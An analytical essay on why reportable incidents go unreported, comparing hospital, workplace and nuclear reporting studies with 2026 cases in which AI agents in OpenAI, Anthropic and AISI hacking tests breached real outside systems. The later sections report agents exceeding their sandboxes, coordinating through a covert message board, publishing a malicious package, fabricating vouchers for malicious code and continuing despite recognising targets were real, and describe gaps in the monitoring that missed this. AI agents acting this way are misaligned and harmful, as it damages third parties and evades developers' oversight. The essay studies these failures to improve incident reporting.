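Employers that broke a given record-keeping rule were no more likely to miss claims than employers that followed it. Missed claims were linked to whether someone's performance review depended on the injury figures. This is the best evidence from any of these industries that reports go missing because people are reluctant to make them, and it suggests that teaching people the rules would not solve the problem.

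It does not rule out a recognition gap, though. Some misunderstandings lead employers to record too much, which would hide the effect of misunderstandings that lead them to record too little. Most of the under-reporters had missed just one claim, which can happen for many reasons. Performance reviews also cannot explain most of the difference, because two-thirds of the under-reporters did not use injury figures in them.

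The difference between shifts suggests a communication problem. Record-keepers tend to work during the day and may not hear about injuries that happen at night. An AI company would have the same problem if its engineers were on call around the clock but the only person who knew the reporting rules worked office hours.

More than half of the employers that Wuellner and Bonauto contacted did not take part, and those with the worst records may have been the least willing to talk. The interviewers promised confidentiality, but they worked for the state department that enforces the rules, so an employer would still find it easier to admit to a misunderstanding than to hiding injuries.

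### Defective parts in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants failed to report defective parts, mainly because companies disagreed with the regulator's auditors about what the rules required. This happened even though nuclear engineers are trained to look for faults and the plants have government inspectors on site.

A 1974 law requires companies that operate nuclear plants to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about defects in safety-related parts that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC implements this duty through a regulation called Part 21. Separate rules require companies to report events, such as the actual loss of a safety function. Suppose a plant has two cooling-water pumps and one fails because of a design flaw. The other keeps running, so the plant has lost no safety function and may have no event to report. But the same flaw could disable pumps at other plants,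 which is why Part 21 covers it.

*Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011), by the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that companies running at least 28% of American reactors did not normally report a defect unless the event rules also required it. They had some justification. When the NRC revised Part 21 in 1991 to reduce duplicate reports, its explanation suggested that a company met its Part 21 obligations by checking an event against the event rules, even if those rules did not require a report. Guidance from 2000 then stated that only parts still "on the shelf" could be reportable under Part 21 alone. The auditors concluded that this guidance conflicted with the 1974 law.

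Even the NRC's inspectors disagreed. One thought an evaluation under the event rules was enough, and another thought Part 21 was mainly the manufacturers' responsibility. Guidance from 1977 was still valid, but newer staff seldom used it. It was a set of questions and answers from public meetings, numbered in a way that senior staff found hard to follow.

To look for missing reports, NRC staff read event reports that companies had filed between December 2009 and September 2010. They found 24 that described an apparent Part 21 defect that the company had not reported as one. The auditors searched an overlapping period and found 11. NRC staff checked those 11 at the auditors' request, agreed about five, and disagreed or could not tell about the rest.

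These counts do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many reportable defects there were. They also come from reports that companies had already filed under the event rules, so they omit defects that never caused a reportable event, which only Part 21 would reveal. The auditors also checked three reactors' control-room logs for one quarter and concluded that for every failure of a safety-related part that a plant reported, several others fell below the threshold of the event rules.

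In many of these cases, plant engineers had found the faulty part and someone had evaluated the event. The company filed no report because it had interpreted the rule as not requiring one, so training engineers to spot defects would not have helped. AI developers may face a similar problem, since one event can fall under state law, the EU Code of Practice and ordinary data-breach rules. A team that has checked the event against one of these might believe it has dealt with them all.

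Confusion may be only part of the explanation. The narrower reading saved companies work, and the NRC had not fined any plant operator over Part 21 reporting for at least eight years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do US nuclear plants have defective parts?* quotes the auditors' finding of confusion, but adds that long-time critics saw the missing reports as part of a pattern of weak enforcement. The NRC had held back from penalties because its own guidance was unclear, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The NRC was also slow to fix the guidance, and its *Status of Recommendations* (2017) shows that staff were still working on the audit's recommendations six years later.

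### Injuries from medical devices

Hospitals have a separate federal duty to report harm from medical devices. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days of becoming aware of it. Hospitals must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. None of the harm events in HHS OIG's later study fell under this duty, so the study does not show how well hospitals comply with it.

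In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals, which it chose because reports had linked them to contaminated duodenoscopes (flexible tubes for examining the gut) and power morcellators (surgical tools that can spread an undetected cancer). In October 2016 Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, said that some of the hospitals had not filed required reports, and that staff were often unaware of the reporting rules or had no training in them.

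Shuren's account supports a recognition gap but cannot show how large it is. He did not compare the number of reportable injuries with the number of reports, and the FDA had picked hospitals where it already suspected a problem. Staff who did not know the rule might not have reported even if they had known it.

### How much of the gap is recognition?

The four industries offer very different evidence.

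| Duty | Independent record | Events not reported | Most likely role of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals: record harm internally | Physicians' review of patients' charts | 86% for 2008; 49% to 65% for 2018 | Large, according to the hospitals |
| Hospitals: report captured harm to government | The same review | 10 of 15 | Small; hospitals knew of the events but misjudged the criteria or lost track |
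| Employers: report injuries to a survey | Compensation claims | 29% in Washington | Partial; mixed with poor communication and incentives |
| Nuclear plants: report defective parts | Event reports filed under other rules | No rate | Small among engineers; companies misread the rule |
| Hospitals: report harm from devices | FDA inspections | No rate | Probably large, but unmeasured |

Hospital staff probably failed to recognise between a quarter and three-fifths of all harm events as reportable. The lower figure comes from the 2018 patients and the higher one from the 2008 patients, and both rely on the hospitals' own explanations. For injuries at work, the share must be below 29%, because that figure includes every kind of omission. This lower ceiling is not surprising, since the employer receives an official notice that names the worker and describes an injury, while nurses receive no such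 notice about harm such as a blood clot.

None of the studies measured workload separately. Staff had failed to report 25% of events even though they usually report events of that kind. The hospital administrators suspected that some of these went unreported because staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would report them. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported all of the 25%, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%. If the administrators were right, giving staff more time and encouragement would still have left most harm unreported.

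Reluctance is harder to estimate because people have reasons to hide it. In all these industries, the explanations came at least partly from people or organisations that could be blamed for the missing reports, and ignorance is safer to admit than concealment. The comparison of employers is valuable because it did not rely on stated motives, and it found that missing reports were linked to incentives but not to knowledge of the rules. A similar comparison between hospitals might well show that failure to recognise events explains a smaller share of missing reports than administrators say.

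### Duties with smaller gaps

Staff in the 2008 hospital sample reported every patient fall. A fall happens at a definite moment, everyone can see it, and hospitals train staff specifically to report it. Infections and blood clots develop over days, and staff reported very few of them. This suggests that people recognise events more easily when they have a clear beginning and a familiar name. But the sample contained only 40 reported events, so it cannot have included many falls.

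Even obvious events can go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 study that found nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. Nobody could have mistaken such a fall for normal, so a clear trigger can remove only one of the reasons that events go unreported.

Scheduled checks also helped. Of the 40 events that hospital staff reported in 2008, 16 were found through routine safety assessments, such as examining the skin of patients at risk of pressure ulcers. A nurse doing such a check only has to complete the form, whether or not anything about the patient seems strange.

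Simple, broad rules seem to work better than precise legal ones. Some employers logged every injury that involved a medical visit, including cases that OSHA did not require. This practice was much more common among employers that reported completely than among those that under-reported. Any supervisor can check whether a worker saw a doctor, whereas applying OSHA's definition requires a judgment about the treatment. The evidence is limited because only 18 employers used this rule, but aviation, nuclear plants and public health services write some of their triggers in a similar way.

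Staff in both hospital studies were no less likely to miss severe events than milder ones. This is a problem for laws like SB 53, which require reports only of the most serious events and so depend on people recognising those events reliably.

Even when staff report an event, the report can be slow to reach the people who need it. Hospital staff entered 11 of the 40 reported events in specialised departmental systems, such as infection logs. The people responsible for safety across the hospital often learned of these only from periodic summaries, in one case at the end of the month. At an AI company, a delay that long would far exceed the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois.

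### Harder and easier for AI developers

Hospitals still miss about half of the harm that reviewers find in the charts, even though medicine has had decades to define harm and has national lists, standard forms and infection control specialists. In 2012, HHS OIG asked two federal agencies to draw up a list of potentially reportable events to educate staff, and both agreed. In 2025, it was still asking them to align their definitions and create a taxonomy of harm, and in 2026 it listed all four of its 2025 recommendations as unimplemented.

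AI developers have no settled catalogue of reportable events, and new models keep producing kinds of events that no list would have included. Developers also lack an agreed way to decide which events staff should have reported. Physicians can usually establish whether a drug made a patient bleed, but it is much harder to establish whether an agent that altered a log was deceiving its developer. Two groups of reviewers might disagree as often as the nuclear auditors and NRC staff did about their 11 cases, in which case any estimate of how many reportable events staff miss would depend on which group's judgment was used.

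On the other hand, AI developers have far better records. A patient's chart contains only what busy staff wrote down or a machine measured, while a transcript can preserve nearly everything an agent read, wrote and ran. A developer can also search old transcripts for a kind of event nobody had thought of at the time, as Anthropic did in August. It could then compare the results with its tickets and ask the engineers involved what they had thought, within days instead of two years.

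A study of AI test runs could not simply copy the hospital studies, which worked because harm is common in hospitals. If six of Anthropic's 141,000 test runs contained a break-in, a random sample of 780 runs, the number of patients in the first hospital study, would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to search nearly all of the runs to find enough events to measure.

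## What staff saw and missed in the 2026 AI agent incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were each testing how well AI agents could hack when the agents acted against real organisations outside the test. These incidents came to light in 2026, and each of the three testers has published a dated account of what people saw and what they did next, which the hospital audits mostly lacked. There is no rate to compare with the hospitals' 14%, because nobody knows how many similar events remain undiscovered.

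### OpenAI, May to July

From 12 May, OpenAI's agents left one another notes in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies them with software packages. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, and many of them to have no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes the notes as a message board.

An internal team saw some of this as early as around 26 May, when it observed an agent using the message board and instances of "disallowed internet access". OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did next. The team may have taken the behaviour for a quirk of training, or it may have been worried and told someone who did nothing. The public account therefore does not show whether the failure was in recognition or escalation. The word "disallowed" comes from a document written three months later, and a ticket from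 May might have described the same access as an agent fetching a file by an odd route.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside its research network, in which something was trying many connection points to see which would respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI writes that the responders also linked the sweep to the message board and to agents using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

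These responders knew much of what had happened, so their advice is more revealing than the silence in May. Any security team would worry about a port sweep by an unknown intruder, but a sweep by a hacking test is easier to accept because the test is meant to attack things. Correctly tracing the alert to ExploitGym gave the responders an ordinary explanation, which may have kept them from asking whether agents should be probing OpenAI's own network.

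That is an inference, since OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The staff may have seen the danger and judged it tolerable, which would be a mistake about risk rather than a failure to recognise the event. They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, since OpenAI does not mention anyone finding evidence of this until July. It also does not mention anyone considering whether to escalate the event, a separate decision from whether to stop the test.

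Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and crashed it, and an alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised user account and altered settings, which showed that someone had taken administrator-level control. They opened a security incident, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by early on 6 July. The same day, OpenAI reported the software flaw behind the compromise to JFrog, Artifactory's maker.

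Part of this event did lead to a prompt report to an outsider. Security teams have a name for a software flaw and a routine for telling the manufacturer about it. OpenAI apparently had no such routine for agents that pass notes to one another, since it is only now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. The company writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by 8 July.

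Early press reports credited OpenAI's staff with more understanding of the incident than the company's own later summary does. After OpenAI described the incident at the Black Hat security conference in August, The Star's *OpenAI models joined forces months ahead of Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that safety staff had shut down the message board in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI cleared the board and believed that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's later summary describes the clearing of the board as a "side effect" of rebuilding Artifactory.

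The difference matters because staff cannot deliberately delete a message board they do not know exists. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, supported the later version in a post on X: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". But responders had linked the port sweep to the message board on 27 June. If both statements are true, the people leading the response did not know about the board, even though some staff had known about it for more than a week and others had seen activity on it nearly six weeks earlier. Knowledge about the drains at Eastern was similarly scattered.

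### How OpenAI learned about Hugging Face

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who told Reuters this, and Fortune (2026) reached the same conclusion after the Black Hat presentation.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was, and it had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

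When an AI agent attacked a company whose website hosts material for testing models, OpenAI's staff saw a sign of it but took it for somebody else's attack, and did not notice that anything was abnormal at OpenAI. The connection looks obvious in hindsight, because less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had discovered that its own agents had seriously compromised an internal service. But OpenAI thought it had closed the hole, and many other people run AI agents.

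On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts connected with Artifactory. About five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says nothing at the time indicated a link to Hugging Face. By then the agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems, and the activity that caused the alert had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, this alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

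A routine request to replace credentials linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Neither company could have made the connection as easily from its own records. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, about 55 days after the internal team's first observation.

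| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board; disallowed internet access | Unknown | Recognition or escalation |
| 27 June | A port sweep, which they traced to a hacking test | Advised that the test could continue | Recognition, or a mistaken judgment about risk |
| 5–6 July | An outage and an administrator-level compromise | Rebuilt the system and told JFrog about the flaw | Recognition of what the agents' communication meant |
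| 11–13 July | Apparently nothing | Nothing | Nobody saw the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked about their own data | Noticing that the attack might involve OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | An alert, then Hugging Face's credentials in the agents' files | Stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face | It held |
| 21 July | The link to Hugging Face, which they had found the day before | Announced OpenAI's responsibility | It held |

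The last two rows cover public disclosure and contact with the victim. They do not show whether any law required a report to a regulator.

### Why the warnings did not add up

OpenAI said that such behaviour does not always fit the usual incident categories, which explains the early July response well. The responders found a compromised server, a standard security problem, and treated it as one. That category did not cover agents cooperating through a software package service.

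This explanation fits 27 June less well. A port sweep is a well-known type of security event, and OpenAI's monitoring and responders treated it as one until the responders learned that it came from a test. They already had a suitable category, so new categories would not have helped unless they also covered behaviour during tests.

On the public evidence, divided work explains what staff missed better than drift of the kind Vaughan found at NASA. One team saw the agents' notes, on-call staff assessed a port sweep, and leaders managed an outage. The signs did become more serious from May to July, and staff let the test continue after the milder event in June, which could suggest drift. But drift requires the same people, or at least people using the same review process, to get used to a problem, and OpenAI's leaders could not have got used to a message board they did not know about. Tickets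 might still show that staff on some of these teams had met similar behaviour many times before.

Unlike any of these teams, the agents could see both the message board and the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Many recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some asked one another what was allowed. If people had done the same, we would say they recognised the problem but did not escalate it. An AI company therefore cannot assume that an agent that knows it is breaking the rules will tell its developer.

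Independent investigators have not assessed how OpenAI's staff responded. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company to study the agents. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the observation in May. METR (2026) adds that the work focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and that OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings for OpenAI, but OpenAI and its lawyers had engaged it as an adviser.

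### Anthropic's unread transcripts

As far as the public record shows, nobody at Anthropic noticed a problem until the company went looking for one, prompted by OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its hacking tests, and it stopped all such tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It told the contractor Irregular and began notifying the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

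The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months, though it needed only about a day to find it.

Some transcripts contained warnings in plain English. In all four runs involved in one break-in, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real, then carried on. Another model reasoned early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A third model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anyone who read any of these passages would have had good reason to ask what was happening, and had time to do so, since the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

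Nobody had arranged for a person to read the test transcripts. A test with fictional targets and supposedly no way out looked low-risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security programme that began in April and temporarily took in about 150 product engineers. It concedes that the programme "missed" evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards, which could easily miss events this rare.

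The victims did not identify what staff had missed. One was a security company whose malware scanner had installed and run a harmful package that Claude had published on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security system detected something abnormal and routinely removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic connected the package with an AI test only through its own search weeks later.

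### The fourth break-in and the corrected account

Even a deliberate search can miss an event. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had left out. They came from tests that had also had internet access, and they included the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

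The July search covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to find these transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The search could therefore miss events in transcripts that nobody had thought to include. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It provides much better evidence than the first, but it looked for events involving the internet, so it would not necessarily reveal an agent that misled its developer inside a sealed environment.

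Anthropic also changed its mind about what kind of event it had found. In July, it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in how the tests were set up. The models had been told they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated.

The later assessment describes two forms of misalignment. Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it was willing to do harm to finish its task. Anthropic based this partly on experiments with the most troubling transcript, in which Claude Mythos 5 published the PyPI package. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm,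 but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to think they came from a real system.

Anthropic now writes that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said. The correction is also uncertain, because some of the evidence for it comes from attempts to read the model's internal state, and Anthropic considers that evidence only weakly suggestive.

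For reporting, the reversal matters more than the final answer. Specialists had the complete transcripts and a week to study them, and they still chose a label they later withdrew. An on-call engineer would have found an incorrect network setting, fixed it and reasonably filed the event as a misconfiguration.

### Did anyone at Anthropic see a sign?

Anthropic has said that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before the July search. An employee might still have seen a symptom of it, such as unexpected traffic leaving a test machine, and assumed it was harmless.

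On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone at either company had observed anomalous activity before 23 July. He was not satisfied with the reply and repeated the question in a second letter, dated 2 September (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether the companies had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that Anthropic had not explained its rules on when staff must escalate an incident to company leaders or report it to the government.

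The answers could change how the case is classified. If no one had collected or read the logs, the event left a trace that nobody saw. If someone had read them and moved on, Anthropic's case would look much more like OpenAI's. Casar's letter is a politician's criticism and presents no evidence that anyone saw a sign. But he also turned out to be right to ask whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

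Casar also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". The timeline partly supports him, because the search began two days after another company's disclosure. However, Anthropic was already expanding its monitoring in other areas and might eventually have included third-party tests, though nobody can tell how long that would have taken.

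### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI found its own incident within days. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it.

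On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident and, within an hour of the alert, had ended every run and isolated the machines. Out-Law reports that AISI briefed authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day.

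After the alert went off, each later step of the response worked. One reason may be that security staff already treat Tor traffic as suspicious. Another is that the alert quickly reached the people running the test, who knew what the agents were supposed to be doing and could read the transcripts. At OpenAI on 27 June, responders worked out which test was involved, but the company does not mention anyone asking the test's owners whether the behaviour was acceptable.

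Timing probably helped AISI as well. Its alert came a week after OpenAI's announcement showed the field that agents could attack real organisations during a test. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people need less evidence to report something once they expect to see it. OpenAI's responders had no such example in June, so comparing the two teams is unfair to OpenAI. The comparison also suggests that publicity about one incident can help other organisations recognise theirs.

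AISI was lucky, too. The agents had been misbehaving for up to three days, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the traffic "after the fact". An agent that pursued the same plan without Tor might not have set off an alarm.

People outside AISI had noticed that something was wrong. A maintainer of the software project refused to approve the malicious code, and a member of the public grew suspicious of a file and opened it in a secure environment. Both protected themselves well. As at Hugging Face, though, the outsiders had good information about the harm but no way of knowing what had caused it, which in this case was a government institute's test.

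AISI also identifies an earlier mistake. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable for older models and "did not revisit" quickly enough as models improved. Unlike NASA's standard, AISI's practice stayed the same while the agents became more dangerous, so an engineer comparing today's test with last month's would have had nothing to report.

### Events nobody saw and events people misread

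Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. That does not show when its staff noticed or whom they told, so the comparison below leaves Meta out.

| Event | How long until responders understood it | What led to the discovery | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | About 10 weeks from the first note | An alert about other activity | Staff saw it but did not recognise or escalate it |
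| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 9 days | The same alert, then contact with the victim | Nobody saw it |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Up to about 3 months | A search after OpenAI's announcement | Apparently nobody saw them |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | About 7 months | Preparing files for METR | Apparently nobody saw it, and the first search missed it |
| AISI's 19 actions | Up to 3 days | A general security alert | Nobody saw them until the alert |

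Staff did not see most of the break-ins, so better recognition alone would not have revealed them. Training Anthropic's engineers to identify a reportable event would have done little good in April if none of them was looking at the transcripts. In the message board case, by contrast, OpenAI had observers, alerts and a diagnosis, but the people who had this information did not understand its importance or did not pass it on. This is the clearest failure of recognition or escalation in the three accounts, and it came before the most damaging attack. If staff had paused the tests on 27 June until they understood the message board, agents could not have used those tests to attack Hugging Face two weeks later.

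Better recognition might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI knew the agents had taken over a server when it stopped their activity on 5 July, yet it restarted the tests two days later. Even if staff had understood the message board, they might still have believed that rebuilding the server was enough.

Staff missed some events and misread others for the same reason. All three organisations watched their tests less closely than other uses of their models or systems. OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents. Anthropic's security work had not covered third-party tests, and AISI relied on monitoring built for its computer systems in general. A test seemed a safe place for a model to misbehave, so the organisations had less reason to collect signs of trouble, and staff had a harmless explanation for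 the signs they did see.

The line between unseen and misread events is also less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic also had warnings that people saw and dismissed, though these concerned training rather than the break-ins. According to Anthropic, its software flagged some flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, but human reviewers rejected some of the flags as false positives, and those environments then stayed in use longer than they should have.

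A heavy workload is a more likely cause of those dismissals than the rarity of problems. Anthropic had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and problems were common. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. Reviewers may also have learned to distrust a tool that was often wrong, and Anthropic says it is trying to make its flags more precise. In either case, having a person review every warning did not guarantee that they would take it seriously.

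### What the organisations' own accounts leave open

Nearly everything known about what staff saw comes from the three organisations that employed them. All three published embarrassing facts, and Anthropic corrected an earlier account that had been more favourable to its models. But each chose which facts to include, and none has published the tickets or messages its staff wrote at the time.

Those records matter because OpenAI's statement that the message board was not apparent to "leaders" leaves open what their subordinates knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company's report contains no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. Readers learn that on-call staff advised against stopping the test, but not what those staff thought the agents were doing or whether anyone disagreed. Lawyers advised OpenAI during its response,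 which is normal but may have made the company cautious about describing what particular people understood.

OpenAI admits that, with "the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The qualification is fair, because a published timeline lists the signals that turned out to matter and omits the hundreds of ordinary alerts around them. To judge whether the advice of 27 June was careless or what most competent engineers would have given, one would need to know how many port sweeps the responders had investigated that month and how many were harmless.

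The accounts also do not mention any engineer wondering whether an event might be legally reportable, or any manager deciding that it was not. They can show that staff did not recognise an event as serious, which people usually do before recognising it as reportable, but not whether anyone thought of a reporting duty and kept quiet.

These are the incidents that reached the public, and they involved outsiders who would have had to be told. Less dramatic events leave less of a record. In a review of its recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had exploited various faults in the tests' containment without compromising any outside system. At least some of these events were near misses by the definition used in older industries, but Anthropic does not say how many there were or whether staff noticed any of them at the time. AISI is still checking its past tests for similar behaviour.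 Casar had asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone about those events. He says the company's reply did not address the question.

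## Whether missing reports are better explained by silence, incentives or narrow law

The published accounts of the 2026 break-ins are consistent with a company failing to recognise that it had something to report, but also with a company that recognised its duty, decided to keep quiet and left that decision out of its account. A sceptic could say that companies report only when it benefits them.

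### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. The condition for reporting is simple. Let *p* be the chance that the authority detects an unreported violation, *s* the sanction if it does, and *r* the sanction for someone who confesses. A violator who cares only about the average cost confesses when

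*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the chance of detection is 10% and the sanction is $1 million, silence costs a violator $100,000 on average, so the violator confesses if the sanction for confessing is any lower. An authority that sets that sanction, *r*, just below the expected sanction for silence, *ps*, induces confessions while barely reducing the expected sanction for committing the violation. The authority also saves the expense of detecting violators who confess, and those violators face a known sanction instead of a 10% risk of a much larger one.

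The condition looks easy to meet under SB 53. A critical safety incident is not itself an offence under the act, which penalises the failure to report one, so *r* is zero unless the report reveals some other breach. But a company also has to consider lawyers, customers and the press. If *c* is the cost of the attention that a report brings, and *d* the cost of the attention if someone else exposes the event, the company reports when

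*r* + *c* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *d*)

Suppose *c* is $2 million and *d* is $3 million (both figures are invented), and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million applies. With a 10% chance of exposure, reporting costs $2 million, while staying silent costs an expected $400,000. The fine would have to exceed $17 million for reporting to cost less. If the chance of exposure were 60%, the existing fine would be enough. California lowers *c* somewhat by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

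The incentive explanation is strongest where *p* is low, as it often is for AI. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are almost the only people who see most kinds of dangerous event before harm occurs, and that they have the least institutional incentive to report them.

However, Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that violators know what they have done. They decide whether to commit a harmful act and then whether to confess to it. Tripling the fine won't prompt a report of an event that everyone involved regards as just a server repair. If a company recognises only 40% of its reportable events, it will report at most 40% of them, even with perfect incentives.

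### What makes companies confess

The best-known test of these incentives comes from environmental law, where the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced one of several kinds of enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both results fit the model, because enforcement makes it riskier to stay silent and immunity reduces the legal risk of disclosing.

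Failed recognition could also explain the enforcement result. An inspection shows staff that the regulator is watching, but it also teaches them what counts as a violation, so they may disclose more afterwards for either reason. At the university that Huising and Silbey studied, coordinators spent years after the inspection finding practices that nobody had thought to question. Immunity is clearer evidence for incentives, because a promise not to prosecute doesn't teach staff to recognise violations.

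Leniency may also encourage companies to disclose minor violations rather than serious ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and concerned paperwork more often than emissions.

A company and its engineers have different incentives. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes for companies to report usually reduce the company's sanctions and often shield the employees involved, while schemes for employees to report are rare. An engineer who raises an event personally faces awkward meetings and delayed work, but saves nothing when the company's fine is reduced. A company could therefore want to report everything while some of its employees have good reason to stay silent.

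### When it pays not to look

Incentives also affect what a company knows. If "discovering" in SB 53 is read narrowly, the reporting deadline never starts for a company that doesn't look for incidents.

In the same invented example, a search of old transcripts costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of finding one reportable event. The company can report what it finds, keep quiet about it, or skip the search. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

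| Choice | With a $1 million fine | With a $17 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Search, and report anything found | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Search, and keep quiet | $280,000 | $600,000 |
| Don't search; the law fines only silence about known events | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Don't search; the law also fines silence about events the company should have found | $80,000 | $400,000 |

Once a company knows about an event, the higher fine works as the legislature intends, because keeping quiet no longer saves money. But the fine also raises the cost of the cheapest way to search from $280,000 to $600,000, while not searching costs no more than before. Even a law that fined companies for events they should have found would not make this search worth its cost.

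Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them, because monitoring helps the government find crimes for which the company will be fined. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed making fines depend on how hard the company had looked for violations. The EPA's Audit Policy similarly waives the whole punitive part of the penalty if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, but only 75% if it found it another way.

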